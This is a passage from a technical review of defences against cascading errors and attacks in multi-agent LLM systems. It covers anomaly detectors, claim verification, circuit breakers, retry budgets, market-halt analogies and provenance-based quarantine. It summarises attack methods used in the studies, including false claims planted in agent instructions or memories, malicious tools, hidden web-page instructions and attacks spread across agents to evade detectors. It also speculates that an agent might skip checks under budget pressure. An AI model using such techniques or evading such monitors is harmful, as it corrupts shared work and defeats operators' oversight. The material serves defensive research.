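hᵢ ← COMB(hᵢ, AGGRⱼ ψ(hⱼ, eᵢⱼ))

Here j runs over the agents that i reads. The function ψ merges each neighbour's vector with the messages on the edge, AGGR pools the results over all neighbours, and COMB merges the pooled result with the agent's own vector. After one update the vector reflects the agent's neighbours, and after two it also reflects those neighbours' own neighbours. A sentence that looks harmless in one place can therefore look suspicious in another, for example when it contradicts everything the agent has just read.

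A last function turns each vector into a probability pᵢ that agent i is under attack. Training adjusts all of these functions to make the following penalty as small as possible on average:

penalty = −[yᵢ · log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) · log(1 − pᵢ)]

The label yᵢ is 1 for an attacked agent and 0 for any other. The penalty is 0.1 if the detector gives an attacked agent a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if it gives a probability of 0.01.

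When G-Safeguard flags an agent, it removes the agent's outgoing links for the next round. Although the detector examines messages, the intervention applies to the whole agent, so it blocks the agent's true claims along with the false ones. In a chain, every later agent also loses its input. Wang and colleagues mention filtering the agent's output or warning the user as gentler options.

The training data for G-Safeguard came from GPT-4o mini agents discussing questions in networks of different densities, with some agents acting as attackers. The attacks used false information in an agent's instructions, malicious tools or false memories. The main measure was the share of agents that behaved wrongly. In a star-shaped network of DeepSeek-V3 agents answering common-sense questions, this share rose from 25% to 74% over three rounds without a defence, and ended at 29% with G-Safeguard. On average,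 G-Safeguard lowered the share by 21 to 22 percentage points for false information in instructions on two of the question sets, 16 for false memories and 13 for malicious tools. A detector trained on networks of eight agents also worked with 65 agents, where it cut the share from 51% to 12%.

The averages don't show that when agents built on Claude 3.5 Haiku faced tool attacks, more of them misbehaved with G-Safeguard than without it in all four layouts (25% against 17% in the star, for example). This may be because the detector cut off honest agents whose messages would have helped the others resist.

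G-Safeguard also assesses agents only at the end of a round, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some are already compromised by the time it identifies an attacker. Its training examples came from agents instructed to mislead, so it is unclear whether it would flag an honest scheduling agent that had misread an email.

### Learning what normal work looks like

A detector can learn from healthy runs, which removes most of the need for attack examples. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) uses autoencoders, neural networks that compress their input and then try to rebuild it. An autoencoder trained only on healthy runs should rebuild those well and unfamiliar runs badly, so LumiMAS raises an alarm when the rebuilt version differs greatly from the input.

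One autoencoder processes 35 measurements of each agent's part of the run, including duration, amount of text processed, failed tool calls and repeated actions. Another processes embeddings of what the language model wrote. A third checks the compressed summaries from both for unusual combinations. Solomon and colleagues simulated more than 2,000 healthy runs for each application they tested. They still needed some labelled failures, because they chose the alarm threshold using 200 further runs, half of them faulty.

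The results of the combined detector depended heavily on the type of failure:

| Failure | Recall per run | False positive rate per run |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in a web page | 94% | 6% |
| Malicious instructions in the user's request | 84% | 24% |
| Made-up answers | 65% | 12% |
| Biased answers | 65% | 33% |
| False entries in a database | 61% | 65% |

Over all seven tests (the second row combines three), recall averaged 77% and the false positive rate 27% per run. LumiMAS did best on the hidden web instructions, which made agents follow links in circles. This changes how long a run takes and how often agents repeat themselves, so it is easy to detect from the measurements.

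The last row is the closest to the calendar example, and the detector flagged healthy runs there slightly more often than faulty ones. Agents that work from a false record behave normally, so the run takes about as long as usual and the text looks ordinary. The autoencoder that read only text did better, with 71% recall, but it raised false alarms on 28% of healthy runs. Merging the measurements and the text before compression instead of after it gave 82% recall and false alarms on 38% of healthy runs.

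The false positive rate also rises when the application changes. When Solomon and colleagues gave the agents in a trip planner a new tool for checking the weather, the rate per run rose from 25% to 89%. Rewording one agent's description raised it only to 27%. Retraining the autoencoder takes little more than an hour on an ordinary processor, but the operator first has to collect new runs and make sure they are healthy. If the scheduling agent misreads dates in the training runs, the autoencoder will treat that error as normal.

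LumiMAS reduces false alarms by having a language model read the log of each flagged run, which it can then classify as harmless. This step cut the false positive rate by about 60% on average. A cut of that size would lower the overall rate from 27% to about 11%, though such a filter can also dismiss real alarms. Running the autoencoders first makes sense because they need about 0.06 seconds per decision, while the fastest language-model judge in the comparison averaged more than 8 seconds. Their speed is less useful than it seems, however, because the tests scored logs of whole runs, and by the end of a run an agent may already have bought the ticket.

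Two other detectors from 2025 make more use of the connections between agents. GUARDIAN also learns by reconstruction, but it rebuilds a graph of the agents and their messages over successive rounds, so it can identify a suspicious agent or link within a run. SentinelAgent combines a graph of the agents' interactions with language-model monitoring. In their review of such defences, Xie and colleagues warn that attacks spread over several agents can evade detectors and that the overhead of monitoring limits its use.

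The detection rates of G-Safeguard and LumiMAS are hard to compare. Wang and colleagues report that G-Safeguard recognised attackers with over 80% accuracy in networks of agents with different roles, but their main results do not separate missed attackers from honest agents wrongly flagged. LumiMAS has a measured false positive rate, but it applies to whole runs. Neither detector can tell whether "The meeting is on Thursday" or "The meeting is on Tuesday" is true without looking at the email, because both are equally normal sentences.

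### Comparing each claim with what is known

Xie and colleagues built a software layer that does examine the evidence. It intercepts every message before other agents receive it. Suppose the scheduling agent writes, "The client meeting is on Thursday at ten, and the client wants a projector." A language model (GPT-4o mini in the experiments) first splits this into claims that the layer can check separately: the meeting is on Thursday, it starts at ten, and the client wants a projector. The layer treats claims about the outside world the same way as claims about the task itself, such as a constraint or an earlier decision.

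It keeps all claims in what Xie and colleagues call a lineage graph, a provenance graph for individual claims. Each node holds a claim with its source and time, and the edges record which claims support or contradict each other. Some claims count as confirmed and the rest as unverified. A second, much smaller model compares each new claim with the confirmed ones and gives it a colour:

- Green means that the claim follows from confirmed claims. The layer sends it on and records it as confirmed.
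- Red means that it contradicts a confirmed claim. The layer blocks it and attaches the conflicting evidence.
- Yellow means that it does neither, so the layer can't yet tell.

The policy determines how the layer handles yellow claims. Under the low-intervention policy (called Speed in the results), the layer tags them as uncertain and sends them on. Under the balanced policy, it verifies yellow claims from influential agents, such as those that summarise or make decisions, and tags the others. Under the strict policy, it verifies all of them. To verify a claim, the layer searches for outside evidence and has a language model decide. A claim that passes turns green, one that fails turns red, and one that remains unresolved stays yellow and keeps its tag.

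A single red claim holds up the whole message. The layer returns the message to the sender with the rejected claim, the evidence against it and an instruction to rewrite. If the client's email is already among the confirmed facts, the scheduling agent gets its message back with a note that the meeting is on Tuesday. To prevent endless loops, the layer allows a fixed number of retries. After that, it drops any claim that is still red, tags any that is still yellow as high-risk and sends it on, and lets the work continue. Xie and colleagues call this cap a circuit breaker, although it stops only claims and keeps the agents running.

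The method depends on the confirmed facts being right. If "Thursday" is wrongly confirmed, the layer will block the agent that later corrects it to Tuesday. It could also block an agent that correctly reports that the client has moved the meeting. The graph records when each claim arrived, but Xie and colleagues describe no rule for retiring a confirmed claim when the facts change.

### Results on attacked tasks

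The tests used data analysis, mathematics and school science questions in three of the six frameworks: the MetaGPT chain, the AutoGen mesh and the LangGraph star. Each run contained one false claim, which Xie and colleagues stated plainly, presented as a matter of compliance, or framed as an urgent security fix. They counted how often the final product was free of the false claim, and how often it was also usable.

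For comparison, they asked each agent to review its own output before sending it. They also adapted two existing guards. AGrail checks whole messages and replaces any it flags as unsafe with a placeholder. A control-flow guard (CFG) checks whether work passes between agents along permitted routes.

| Defence | Avoided infection | Safe and usable result | Tokens per safe result | Seconds per safe result |
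|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Claim checking, low-intervention | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Claim checking, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Claim checking, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| CFG | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

AGrail and CFG score reasonably well in the first column only because a team that produces nothing usable can still count as uninfected. When AGrail replaces a message, the next agent loses everything in it, including the parts it needs. The claim-checking layer instead asks for a rewrite, so the rest of the message usually gets through. The comparison is a little unfair to CFG, because Xie and colleagues modelled it on a defence against attacks that redirect the flow of work, and a false claim need not do that.

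The token column averages over successful runs only, so it understates how many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) both guards use per usable result. If failed runs used about as many tokens as successful ones, each usable result would take about 181,000 tokens with AGrail and 83,000 with CFG, compared with 62,000 under the strict policy and 24,000 under low intervention.

Strict checking therefore uses about two and a half times as many tokens as low intervention and produces five more safe results in every hundred. The balanced policy's token use depends on the layout. It used about as many tokens as the strict policy in the LangGraph star, presumably because so many messages come from the hub, but about as many as low intervention in the AutoGen mesh.

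All three policies performed worst with LangGraph. When the false claim was presented as a security fix, each policy avoided infection in only 77% of runs, so more verification made no difference. When it was presented as a compliance matter, the low-intervention policy did so in 58% of runs and the other two in about 85%. An operator who expects attacks disguised as legitimate instructions should probably plan around these figures instead of the averages.

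Xie and colleagues removed parts of the layer one at a time under the strict policy to find out which ones mattered. Without any defence, 2.2% of runs avoided infection. With detection but no blocking or rewriting, 3.1% did, though these runs used almost five times as many tokens. Detecting false claims therefore helped little unless the layer also stopped them. With blocking but no detection, 14.4% of runs avoided infection.

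Checking whole messages succeeded 40% of the time. Xie and colleagues caution that this result varied widely between runs, but the standard deviation of 49 percentage points is no reason to distrust it, because any yes-or-no outcome with a 40% success rate has that standard deviation. Splitting messages into claims seems to account for a large part of the layer's success.

The ablation also makes the 89% under low intervention rather surprising. That policy can't confirm anything new, because it skips verification and marks a claim green only if it already follows from confirmed ones. If tags alone do little, most of the protection must come from facts recorded before the false claim arrived, probably in the task description. In the office, low intervention might work well if the layer had the client's email from the start, but badly if it had only the scheduling agent's summary.

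Xie and colleagues also refitted their contagion model to some of the defended runs. In the AutoGen mesh, β fell from 0.26 to 0.05 under both the low-intervention and the strict policy. The share of agents infected at the end fell from 76% to 17% under the low-intervention policy and to 8% under the strict one. However, the fitted correction rate δ also fell, from 0.10 to 0, although they had designed the layer to increase it. The growth factor g dropped from 1.68 to 1.15, still above 1. If these estimates hold, the layer only slows the error down, and an error that starts small would still double about every five rounds. The test runs were too short for this to matter much, but it might matter in a network that runs all day.

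### Needless blocking in healthy runs

Xie and colleagues report no runs with the defence on and no attack, so they give no false positive rate for the layer. This is a serious gap because most messages in a working office contain no planted claims, and the layer would hold up any message with a true claim that it mistakenly labelled red.

The runs with a plainly stated false claim offer a partial substitute, since agents mostly ignored such claims even without a defence. Under the three policies, 0% to 5% of these runs ended with an uninfected but unusable result, compared with 0% to 3% under self-review, which blocks nothing. The layer therefore seems to have ruined few tasks. For AGrail the share was 52% to 92%, which suggests that it blocked a lot of legitimate work.

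These figures still don't measure how many true claims the layer sent back for rewriting before a task succeeded. Xie and colleagues tested the small model that assigns the colours, using claims from real logs and some written by hand. It labelled 71% of them correctly. They were mainly concerned about false claims being labelled green, and the model gave a green label to only 2.3% of the claims that did not follow from the evidence. They do not report how often it labelled a harmless claim red, the error that would interrupt healthy work.

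The test was also small. All the percentages would fit a set of 52 claims, in which the model labelled five green and got four of those right. A larger version of the same model scored 83% with no false greens and also ran faster in this test, but Xie and colleagues used the small one because their computing resources were limited.

Needless blocking could well be more common outside the laboratory. Most of the test questions had answers that could be checked against a reference source, and Xie and colleagues built the knowledge base for verification themselves. Much of what office agents tell each other can't be looked up. A strict policy would require a lot of checking for such claims and still leave many of them yellow. Low intervention would tag so many claims that the agents reading them might learn nothing from the tags.

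### Choosing which steps to check

If checking everything is too expensive, an operator has to decide where checks do the most good. Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Sherlock*, approached this by deliberately breaking workflows. They ran each workflow normally, introduced a fault at one step, reran everything after it, and measured how much worse the final answer became. With Δ as the loss of accuracy, a step's vulnerability is the average over the different faults:

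vulnerability(n) = E[Δ | fault at step n]

The faults imitated common failures, in proportions based on failures observed in agent networks. About 53% replaced a step's output with a faulty one, 29% changed the step's instructions, and 19% removed some of the earlier conversation. Ro and colleagues also turned off random sampling in the language model, since otherwise the answer might have changed even without a fault.

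Across more than 100 workflows and 15,000 recorded runs, faults did the most damage at the last step, where no later step can correct them. Faults at the first step were the next most damaging, because a misread instruction affects everything that follows. Middle steps that combined more inputs were more vulnerable than those that combined fewer. Sherlock therefore checks the last step, then the first, then the others in order of their number of inputs, starting with those that have the most, until the budget runs out. For the same budget, this gave more accurate results than spacing the checks evenly or placing them at random.

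Ro and colleagues found that the number of later steps that used an output made little or no difference, while Xie and colleagues found that errors from a hub spread much further than errors from a leaf. These findings seem to conflict because the studies measured different things. Xie and colleagues counted how many agents adopted the error, whereas Ro and colleagues looked only at the final answer, and later steps had often repaired the damage by then. Which measure is more useful depends on what the agents do before the final answer. In the office, the weekly briefing may be correct at the end of the run even though another agent has already acted on the error and bought a ticket for Thursday. An operator should therefore also check steps that spend money or contact outsiders, wherever they come in the workflow.

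Sherlock also chooses how to check each step. The options include having the model criticise its own answer, asking a larger model to do so, taking the majority of several attempts, and letting two models debate. In the worst cases, one check took 29 times as long as running without it, or cost 53 times as much. More expensive checks weren't always better, and some made the answers less accurate. For each task, a small trained model therefore picks the check with the highest expected value of

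utility = accuracy gain − λ · cost

where λ sets how much accuracy the operator wants for the money.

To save time, Sherlock lets later steps start while a check is still running. If the check fails, it discards their work and returns to the last verified output. This usually pays off because most checks leave the answer unchanged. With a probability m that the check agrees with the original answer, the expected waste is

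waste = (1 − m) · (cost of running and checking the steps that went ahead)

If m is 0.8 and the later steps cost 15 cents in total, the expected waste is 3 cents.

Sherlock improved accuracy by an average of 18.3% over unchecked workflows on three benchmarks of instruction-following, mathematics and programming. Its checks cost 26% less than those of AFlow, a method that searches for good workflows by trial and error. Letting later steps start before the checks finished cut the average time to a fully verified answer by 22% to 49%, depending on the benchmark. The agents in these tests ran on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a stronger one would probably make fewer mistakes for the checks to fix.

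Running ahead is riskier for agents that act on the world. Sherlock can discard and rewrite a paragraph or a piece of code, but it can't take back an email to a client. To avoid unnecessary reruns, it keeps the later work when the corrected answer closely resembles the original. Ro and colleagues found that their similarity measures were no better than chance at telling whether two answers were equivalent in mathematics and code, so Sherlock always reruns the later work for those tasks. For instruction-following and tool use, it relies on a measure of shared word order. If "The client meeting is on Thursday at ten in room four" is corrected to say "Tuesday", the two sentences still share ten of their eleven words in the same order. Sherlock could easily treat the correction as a change of wording and keep later work based on the wrong day, such as a ticket booked for Thursday.

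## Fixed limits that halt work when they are crossed

Enforcing a fixed limit takes almost no time because the software only compares a count with the limit, whereas checking claims is slow because it requires deciding whether each one is true. An operator might allow each run 50 steps and $5 of model use, and have the software stop any run that exceeds either. The comparison always gives the same result for the same numbers and leaves a log that an auditor can check against the rule. It also works the same way whether the agent is confused or an attacker has hijacked it, so nobody has to work out which.

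Fixed limits can catch failures that trust scores and claim checks miss. In Ma and colleagues' credit workflow, service agents jointly exceeded the company's cap. Checking each credit against a shared running total could block any that would push the total over the cap, as long as agents reserve the amount before they pay it. Otherwise, two agents could check the total at the same moment and both issue credits that together exceed the cap.

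Fixed limits can also stop loops. An agent that repeatedly plans, calls a tool and reads the result may never conclude that the job is done. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) lists limits that can end such a loop, including maximum turns, timeouts and budgets. The popular frameworks offer some of them, and LangChain warns that disabling its iteration limit may cause infinite loops. *Token Budgets* (2026) collects 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which agents in production overran their budgets, each backed by a public issue or code change on GitHub. The cases come from 21 projects, so the problem isn't limited to one toolkit, but they don't show how often overruns happen.

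### The three states of a circuit breaker

A spending cap stops a run for good, whereas a software circuit breaker blocks calls temporarily and then tests whether they work again. As in electrical wiring, "closed" means that current flows, so a closed breaker lets calls through. It also counts failures, and if there are too many, it opens and rejects every call immediately. After a cooling-off period, it becomes half-open and lets a few trial calls through. It closes if they succeed and opens again if one fails.

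Suppose the scheduling agent sends a request to a room-booking agent every five seconds, through a breaker with these settings:

- The failure threshold is 50% of calls.
- The time window is the last 60 seconds, and it must contain at least 10 calls.
- The cooling-off period is 30 seconds.
- Two trial calls must succeed before the breaker closes.

At 10:00:00 the room-booking agent loses its connection to its language model. The connection returns at 10:01:12.

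| Time | What happens | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 to 10:00:20 | Five requests fail, so the window holds 5 failures in 12 calls (42%) | Closed |
| 10:00:25 | A sixth request fails, which makes 6 in 12 (50%) | Open |
| 10:00:30 to 10:00:50 | The breaker rejects five requests | Open |
| 10:00:55 | The cooling-off period ends and a trial call fails | Open |
| 10:01:00 to 10:01:20 | The breaker rejects five more requests | Open |
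| 10:01:25 | A trial call succeeds | Half-open |
| 10:01:30 | Another trial call succeeds | Closed |

With the breaker, seven requests reached the failing agent instead of 15. The breaker also rejected two requests, at 10:01:15 and 10:01:20, that would have succeeded. With a shorter cooling-off period, the breaker rejects fewer such requests but sends more trial calls to an agent that is still down.

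Settings vary widely in practice. Velida's *Preventing Cascading Failures in AI Agents* describes a Microsoft library whose breaker opens by default when 10% of calls in a 30-second window fail. With a threshold this low, it matters how many calls the breaker requires before it can open. If a healthy service fails 2% of the time, 10 calls have an 18% chance of including at least one failure, which is enough to open the breaker. With 100 calls, the chance of reaching 10% is about 1 in 29,000. The breaker in The Main Thread, a programming newsletter, therefore ignores failure rates until it has recorded enough calls.

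The operator also has to decide which errors count as failures. Martin Fowler's *Circuit Breaker* points out that some errors are a normal part of the work and should not trip the breaker. If an agent asks for a room on 31 June, the booking service should refuse, and counting the refusal as a failure would penalise the service for the agent's mistake.

### How retries multiply

Programs often retry failed calls, and several layers of software may do so independently. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter from its handbook on running large services, gives the example of a web page, a frontend and a backend that each make up to four attempts. If the database is down, each layer can try four times for every request it receives, so one click can cause 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 database calls.

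This is easy to overlook in normal operation. If each call fails independently with probability p, the three layers together behave like one layer that makes up to 64 attempts, and the average number of calls per request is

calls = 1 + p + p² + … + p⁶³ = (1 − p⁶⁴) ÷ (1 − p)

The average rises from 1.01 calls at a 1% failure rate to 2 at 50%, 10 at 90%, and 64 in a complete outage, so the extra load is greatest when the service is least able to handle it.

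Agents can add another layer of retries. If a supervising agent also assigns a failing job up to a total of four times, the 64 calls can become 256. Velida notes that an agent's retries are also expensive because each one sends the conversation back to the language model. A breaker lower down protects the calendar service but may not limit the model bill, since the agent may retry after each instant rejection.

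The engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) recommends at most two or three retries per operation across the whole stack, with only one layer allowed to make them. Google also suggests a retry budget for each server process, such as 60 per minute, after which the process stops retrying failed requests. It also recommends separating temporary errors from permanent ones, because retrying a request that can never succeed, such as booking a room for 31 June, is useless.

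### Caps, separate pools and fallbacks

Step caps and spending caps are the simplest limits for agents. In a case study in *SPOQ* (2026), which presents a system of agents that write software together, one runaway agent used about $15 of tokens before anyone noticed. The paper extrapolates this to more than $100 an hour for ten or more agents in parallel. It recommends warning at 80% of the budget, slowing work at 90% and halting at 100%. The right budget depends on how much healthy runs vary. A cap that 99% of past healthy runs stayed under will stop about one healthy run in a hundred, and more if the work gets harder.

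A limit on delegation depth caps how many times in a row agents can hand a task on. If each agent can pass parts of its task to three others, a limit of three levels allows at most 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 helpers. A fourth level would add up to 81 more.

A cap on messages per minute delays a cascade without making it smaller. The growth factor g in Xie and colleagues' model applies to each round, and the cap only makes the rounds take longer, which may give a detector or a person time to act. Capping the number of rounds limits the damage. In the six-agent mesh described earlier, each agent's chance of holding the wrong date rose from 1% to about 8% after two rounds and 76% after five. A limit of two rounds would prevent most of that rise, but it would also cut off every honest discussion at that point.

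*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) recommends that each run finish in a named end state, that errors never count as success, and that operators add a detector for runs that make no progress. The paper reports no experiments, but the reasoning is sound. If an agent reaches its step cap after buying the train ticket but before reserving the room, it should report that it stopped early. Otherwise the briefing agent may list the whole trip as arranged.

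One faulty job can use up an allowance shared by the whole network. Engineers prevent this with bulkheads, separate pools of resources named after the walls that keep a leak from flooding an entire ship. Google gives the example of a service without bulkheads that has 1,000 threads (slots for handling requests) and receives 1,000 requests a second, each of which normally takes a tenth of a second. Then 5% of requests begin to hang until a deadline of 100 seconds. The hanging requests need 50 × 100 = 5,000 threads and the healthy ones need 95, but they all share the same 1,000. The service can handle only about 1,000 ÷ 5,095, or 20%, of its requests, and the other 80% fail.

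One of Google's remedies is to limit each client to 25% of the threads. If all the hanging requests came from one client, 750 threads would remain for work that needs about 95. The office could likewise give invoices and meetings separate model quotas and budgets, so that a loop in scheduling can't stop payments. However, one quota or budget may go unused while another runs out.

When a breaker opens, the agents need a fallback, such as older data or a reduced service. Velida's assistant for personal health data, for example, keeps copies of recent tool results for five minutes to an hour. But a fallback can itself start a cascade. The stored calendar may still contain the wrong Thursday, and Velida warns that an agent given partial data may invent the rest. The fallback should therefore mark what is missing or out of date. Google adds that code which rarely runs often doesn't work, so an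 operator should test the fallback regularly.

### OWASP's guidance on cascading failures

In December 2025, OWASP, a community that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). Cascading failures are eighth on the list (ASI08), which summarises the problem as "False signals cascaded through automated pipelines with escalating impact". The list presents all ten risks as things that have already happened, but it names an incident for only six, and cascading failures are not among them.

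OWASP's definition, as Velida quotes it, begins with "an initial malfunction in one agent or component" that sets off further failures. Its ten guidelines start from the assumption that models, tools and outside sources will sometimes be unavailable. One guideline is to "detect fast-spreading commands and throttle or pause on anomalies". According to the training company SecureFlag, the guidance also recommends quotas, progress caps and circuit breakers between the planner, which decides what to do, and the executor, which does it. In the office, such a breaker could stop a burst of 40 ticket purchases before the booking agent made them.

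Besides limits, OWASP's guidelines call for an independent policy check on planned actions and for validation or human review before risky output reaches other agents. These checks are needed because counting calls or failures doesn't show whether the content is right.

### Wrong answers that return no error

When the scheduling agent enters the meeting for Thursday, which is the wrong day, the calendar service reports success because the date is valid. The ticket purchase and room reservation also succeed. A breaker that counts failed calls therefore records a failure rate of 0% and never opens, whatever its settings. Spending and step caps don't help either, since booking the wrong day takes as many steps as booking the right one.

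Fixed limits work on faults that change how much an agent does, such as loops and floods of messages, but they are weak with false records. LumiMAS had the same strength and weakness.

An operator could instead have the breaker count failed content checks, though the limit would then depend on the checker's judgement. For example, the breaker might open when a claim checker rejects at least 5 of an agent's last 10 messages. If the checker wrongly rejects 10% of good messages and its errors are independent, an honest agent has about a 1 in 600 chance of tripping the breaker in any given ten messages. But the errors may not be independent. A checker with an outdated date for the meeting would reject every correct message about it, and the breaker would then cut off the agent that had the right date.

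### When a breaker turns a partial failure into a total one

Even for ordinary errors, some engineers doubt that breakers help. In *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, Brooker (2022), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, considers a database that stores names in three parts, or shards: A to H, I to R and S to Z. A surge of requests overloads the first shard while the other two work normally. If the breaker treats the whole database as down, users of the other two shards lose a service that was working for them, and if it doesn't, the breaker has no effect. Brooker concludes that large systems are built to fail partially and that breakers turn partial failures into complete ones.

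Changing the threshold doesn't help when one breaker covers several shards and only one of them is failing. Suppose three shards each receive a third of the calls and every call to the first one fails, so the overall failure rate is 33%. With a threshold of 10%, the breaker opens and blocks calls to the working shards too, which raises the failure rate to 100%. With a threshold of 50%, it stays closed and calls keep reaching the overloaded shard.

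The usual response is to make breakers narrower. *Circuit Breakers (State Machines, Hysteresis, and Fast Failure)*, a guide for programmers, recommends scoping each breaker by caller, service and operation instead of using a single global one. An office could have one for each combination of client and tool, so that an expired permission on one client's calendar wouldn't block the rest. Narrower breakers take longer to detect failures, however. A breaker that receives 120 calls a minute reaches a minimum of 10 calls in five seconds, but if the operator splits the same traffic evenly among 60 breakers, each one needs five minutes.

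Brooker argues that the caller has to predict whether a call will work, usually without knowing how the service is divided internally. The service could report which part is overloaded, but this would complicate both the service and the caller. In a follow-up, *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers* (2022), Brooker considers a suggestion from readers that the breaker should block only retries and let every first attempt through. Jane and Tracy would keep their service, and the overloaded shard would receive one call per request instead of several. This works well for overload but doesn't stop an agent whose first attempt is harmful.

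How narrow a breaker should be therefore depends on whether the failures share a cause. One overloaded shard is weak evidence of trouble in neighbouring shards. But if an attacker has changed the scheduling agent's instructions, a wrong date for one client is evidence that the agent's entries for other clients may be wrong too, so a breaker for that client alone would be too narrow.

### The record of stock-market halts

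*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes circuit breakers for whole economies of AI agents. Signs of trouble, such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents, would trigger them. The response could range from higher transaction costs for a few fast-moving agents to a pause on all non-essential activity. The proposal draws on finance, where exchanges have decades of experience halting trade among people and programs that react to each other.

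On 19 October 1987, US share prices fell by more than 20%. A presidential commission blamed poor information flow, among other things, and recommended halts that would give traders time to communicate. The New York Stock Exchange first closed early under the resulting rules in October 1997, after the Dow Jones index dropped 550 points. Arthur Levitt, then head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), considered the halt unnecessary. Prices had risen so much since the exchange set its limits in points that the drop was only about 7%. The limits are now percentages. A fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 index stops trading for at least 15 minutes (except near the close), and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Caps for agents can similarly become outdated when token prices change or a new model takes more steps.

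In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The market-wide breaker, then set at 10%, did not trip, but one heavily traded futures contract in Chicago paused automatically for five seconds. Regulators later reported that prices there steadied and began to recover after the pause. This gives some support to short, local interruptions, although a single episode can't show what would have happened without the pause. Some individual shares kept trading at absurd prices, as low as one cent, and the SEC introduced halts for single stocks.

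There were also problems with those narrower breakers on 24 August 2015, when SEC staff counted 1,278 halts in 471 stocks and funds. Many of the funds held baskets of shares, and traders found it hard to price a fund while some of its shares weren't trading. Some funds fell much further than the shares they held. Narrow breakers resolve Brooker's objection only if the parts of a system can work separately, and in an agent network they often can't. If a breaker stops the calendar agent, the agents that depend on it may carry on with incomplete information.

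China's stock market circuit breaker took effect in January 2016 and lasted less than a week. A 5% move in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. The index crossed both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January, when the whole trading day lasted under half an hour. The authorities suspended the rule from 8 January.

A fixed limit may help cause the halt it triggers, because traders rush to sell before they are locked in. This is called the magnet effect. Michael Goldstein and Kenneth Kavajecz (2004) found signs of it in New York in October 1997, when traders sped up as the limit approached. David Cho and colleagues (2003) found that share prices in Taiwan accelerated towards their daily upper limit, with weaker evidence for the lower one. David Abad and Roberto Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect on the Spanish exchange, where reaching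 a limit leads to an auction of a few minutes. In March 2020 the US market reached its first limit, a 7% fall, on four days. It never reached the second, at 13%, although it closed about 12% down on one of those days.

These results may be compatible, because traders have more reason to rush if a halt will stop them from trading for the rest of the day, as in China, than if they can trade again minutes later, as in Spain. China's limits were also only two percentage points apart, so after the first halt a small further fall was enough to close the market. But a market that has just lost 5% is more likely than usual to lose another 2% even without a breaker, so we can't tell from the Chinese episode alone whether the breaker contributed to the further fall.

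The comparison between traders and agents is weakest on motive. Traders hurry because they have their own money at stake and know where the limit is. Agents in an office have one owner and nothing to sell, and the operator can keep the limit out of their instructions. An agent that can see the limit might also hurry, for example by skipping a check because its budget is nearly gone. That is only a guess, though Ma and colleagues found fewer wrong emails after they removed time pressure from a workflow.

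Markets also have a public price that measures trouble fairly directly, and agent networks have no equivalent. A market halt is meant to give people time to gather information, but agents learn nothing from a pause unless someone investigates in the meantime and decides when to restart them. A halted market also leaves every share with its owner, but if a breaker stops the office halfway through, the ticket for Thursday is already paid for, and the operator still has to find out which other finished tasks used the wrong date.

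## Tracing a fault and stopping only what it reached

If the office keeps a provenance graph, an operator can look up which tasks used the wrong date. This lookup matters most while the work is still running. By the time an alarm fires on the scheduling agent's entry, the booking agent may already have read it and can buy the ticket without further input from the scheduling agent. Isolating the scheduling agent at that point would not stop the purchase, and halting the whole office would also stop the invoices.

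*Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) covers 614 runs of a multi-agent system and finds that common guardrails often fail to intercept contaminated information. In *AIRLOCK*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) measured how far a fault spreads before the alarm goes off in a small smart-home service. Its assistant answers users and switches a desk lamp, following a schedule that a planning agent supplies once at the start. A separate automation agent controls two other devices and never reads the schedule.

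The researchers corrupted the schedule and raised an alarm 15 seconds after the assistant started work. By then, a median of 15 of the 81 tasks had used the bad schedule and seven wrong lamp commands had gone out. Another 13 wrong commands were still to come, the first 7.6 seconds later. In the seven workflows used for their main tests, agents had issued only 1 of 76 preventable harmful actions when the alarm fired. Cancelling queued actions would have missed the other 75, because they came from work that had not yet started.

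### Recording who used what

Airlock traces a fault through the network and blocks what it could still cause. Each computer in the network (a site) runs a supervising program. Agents have no passwords of their own for devices or the message network, so every message, file and outside action passes through this program, which logs it. A central coordinator merges the logs into a provenance graph, with an arrow from each output to whatever used it. Arrows also link successive turns of a conversation, since a later turn can draw on anything said earlier.

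When an alarm names a faulty output, Airlock follows the arrows forward. An execution is one attempt by an agent at a task. With X₀ as the set of faulty origins, an execution or output v is tainted if

v ∈ X₀, or there is an arrow u → v such that u is tainted and t_taint(u) ≤ t_use(u → v)

Here t_taint(u) is when u became tainted, and t_use is when v used it. Suppose the booking agent reads the wrong date at 9:10. An expense total it sent to the accounts agent at 9:07 stays clean, but a ticket request it sends at 9:12 is tainted, and so is anything that relies on that request.

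### Full quarantine and the minimum cut

Airlock's default response is full quarantine. It pauses every tainted execution, revokes that execution's permission to send anything out, and holds every tainted file, message and pending action. In the office, this would stop the ticket, the room and the confirmation, while invoices would continue. Full quarantine needs no calculation, but it stops even the harmless things a tainted agent does, such as answering a colleague's question about parking.

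The alternative, which Zhan and colleagues call the optimized cut, is a minimum cut. The operator first marks some actions as protected, meaning that tainted work must never carry them out. Buying a ticket might be protected and answering a colleague might not. Airlock then draws a graph of the work in progress, along with the next steps that each agent's permissions allow, and solves

minimise Σ c(a) over the chosen switches a, such that no path leads from tainted work to a protected action

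A switch is anything Airlock can turn off, from a single message to an agent's right to use a tool. For each switch a, c(a) estimates how much healthy work would stop if Airlock turned it off.

Suppose two agents have read the wrong Thursday. The travel agent is about to buy a ticket and send a request for a room. The assistant is about to email the client, and it also answers colleagues. Airlock has five switches:

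| Switch | What it blocks | Cost |
|---|---|---|
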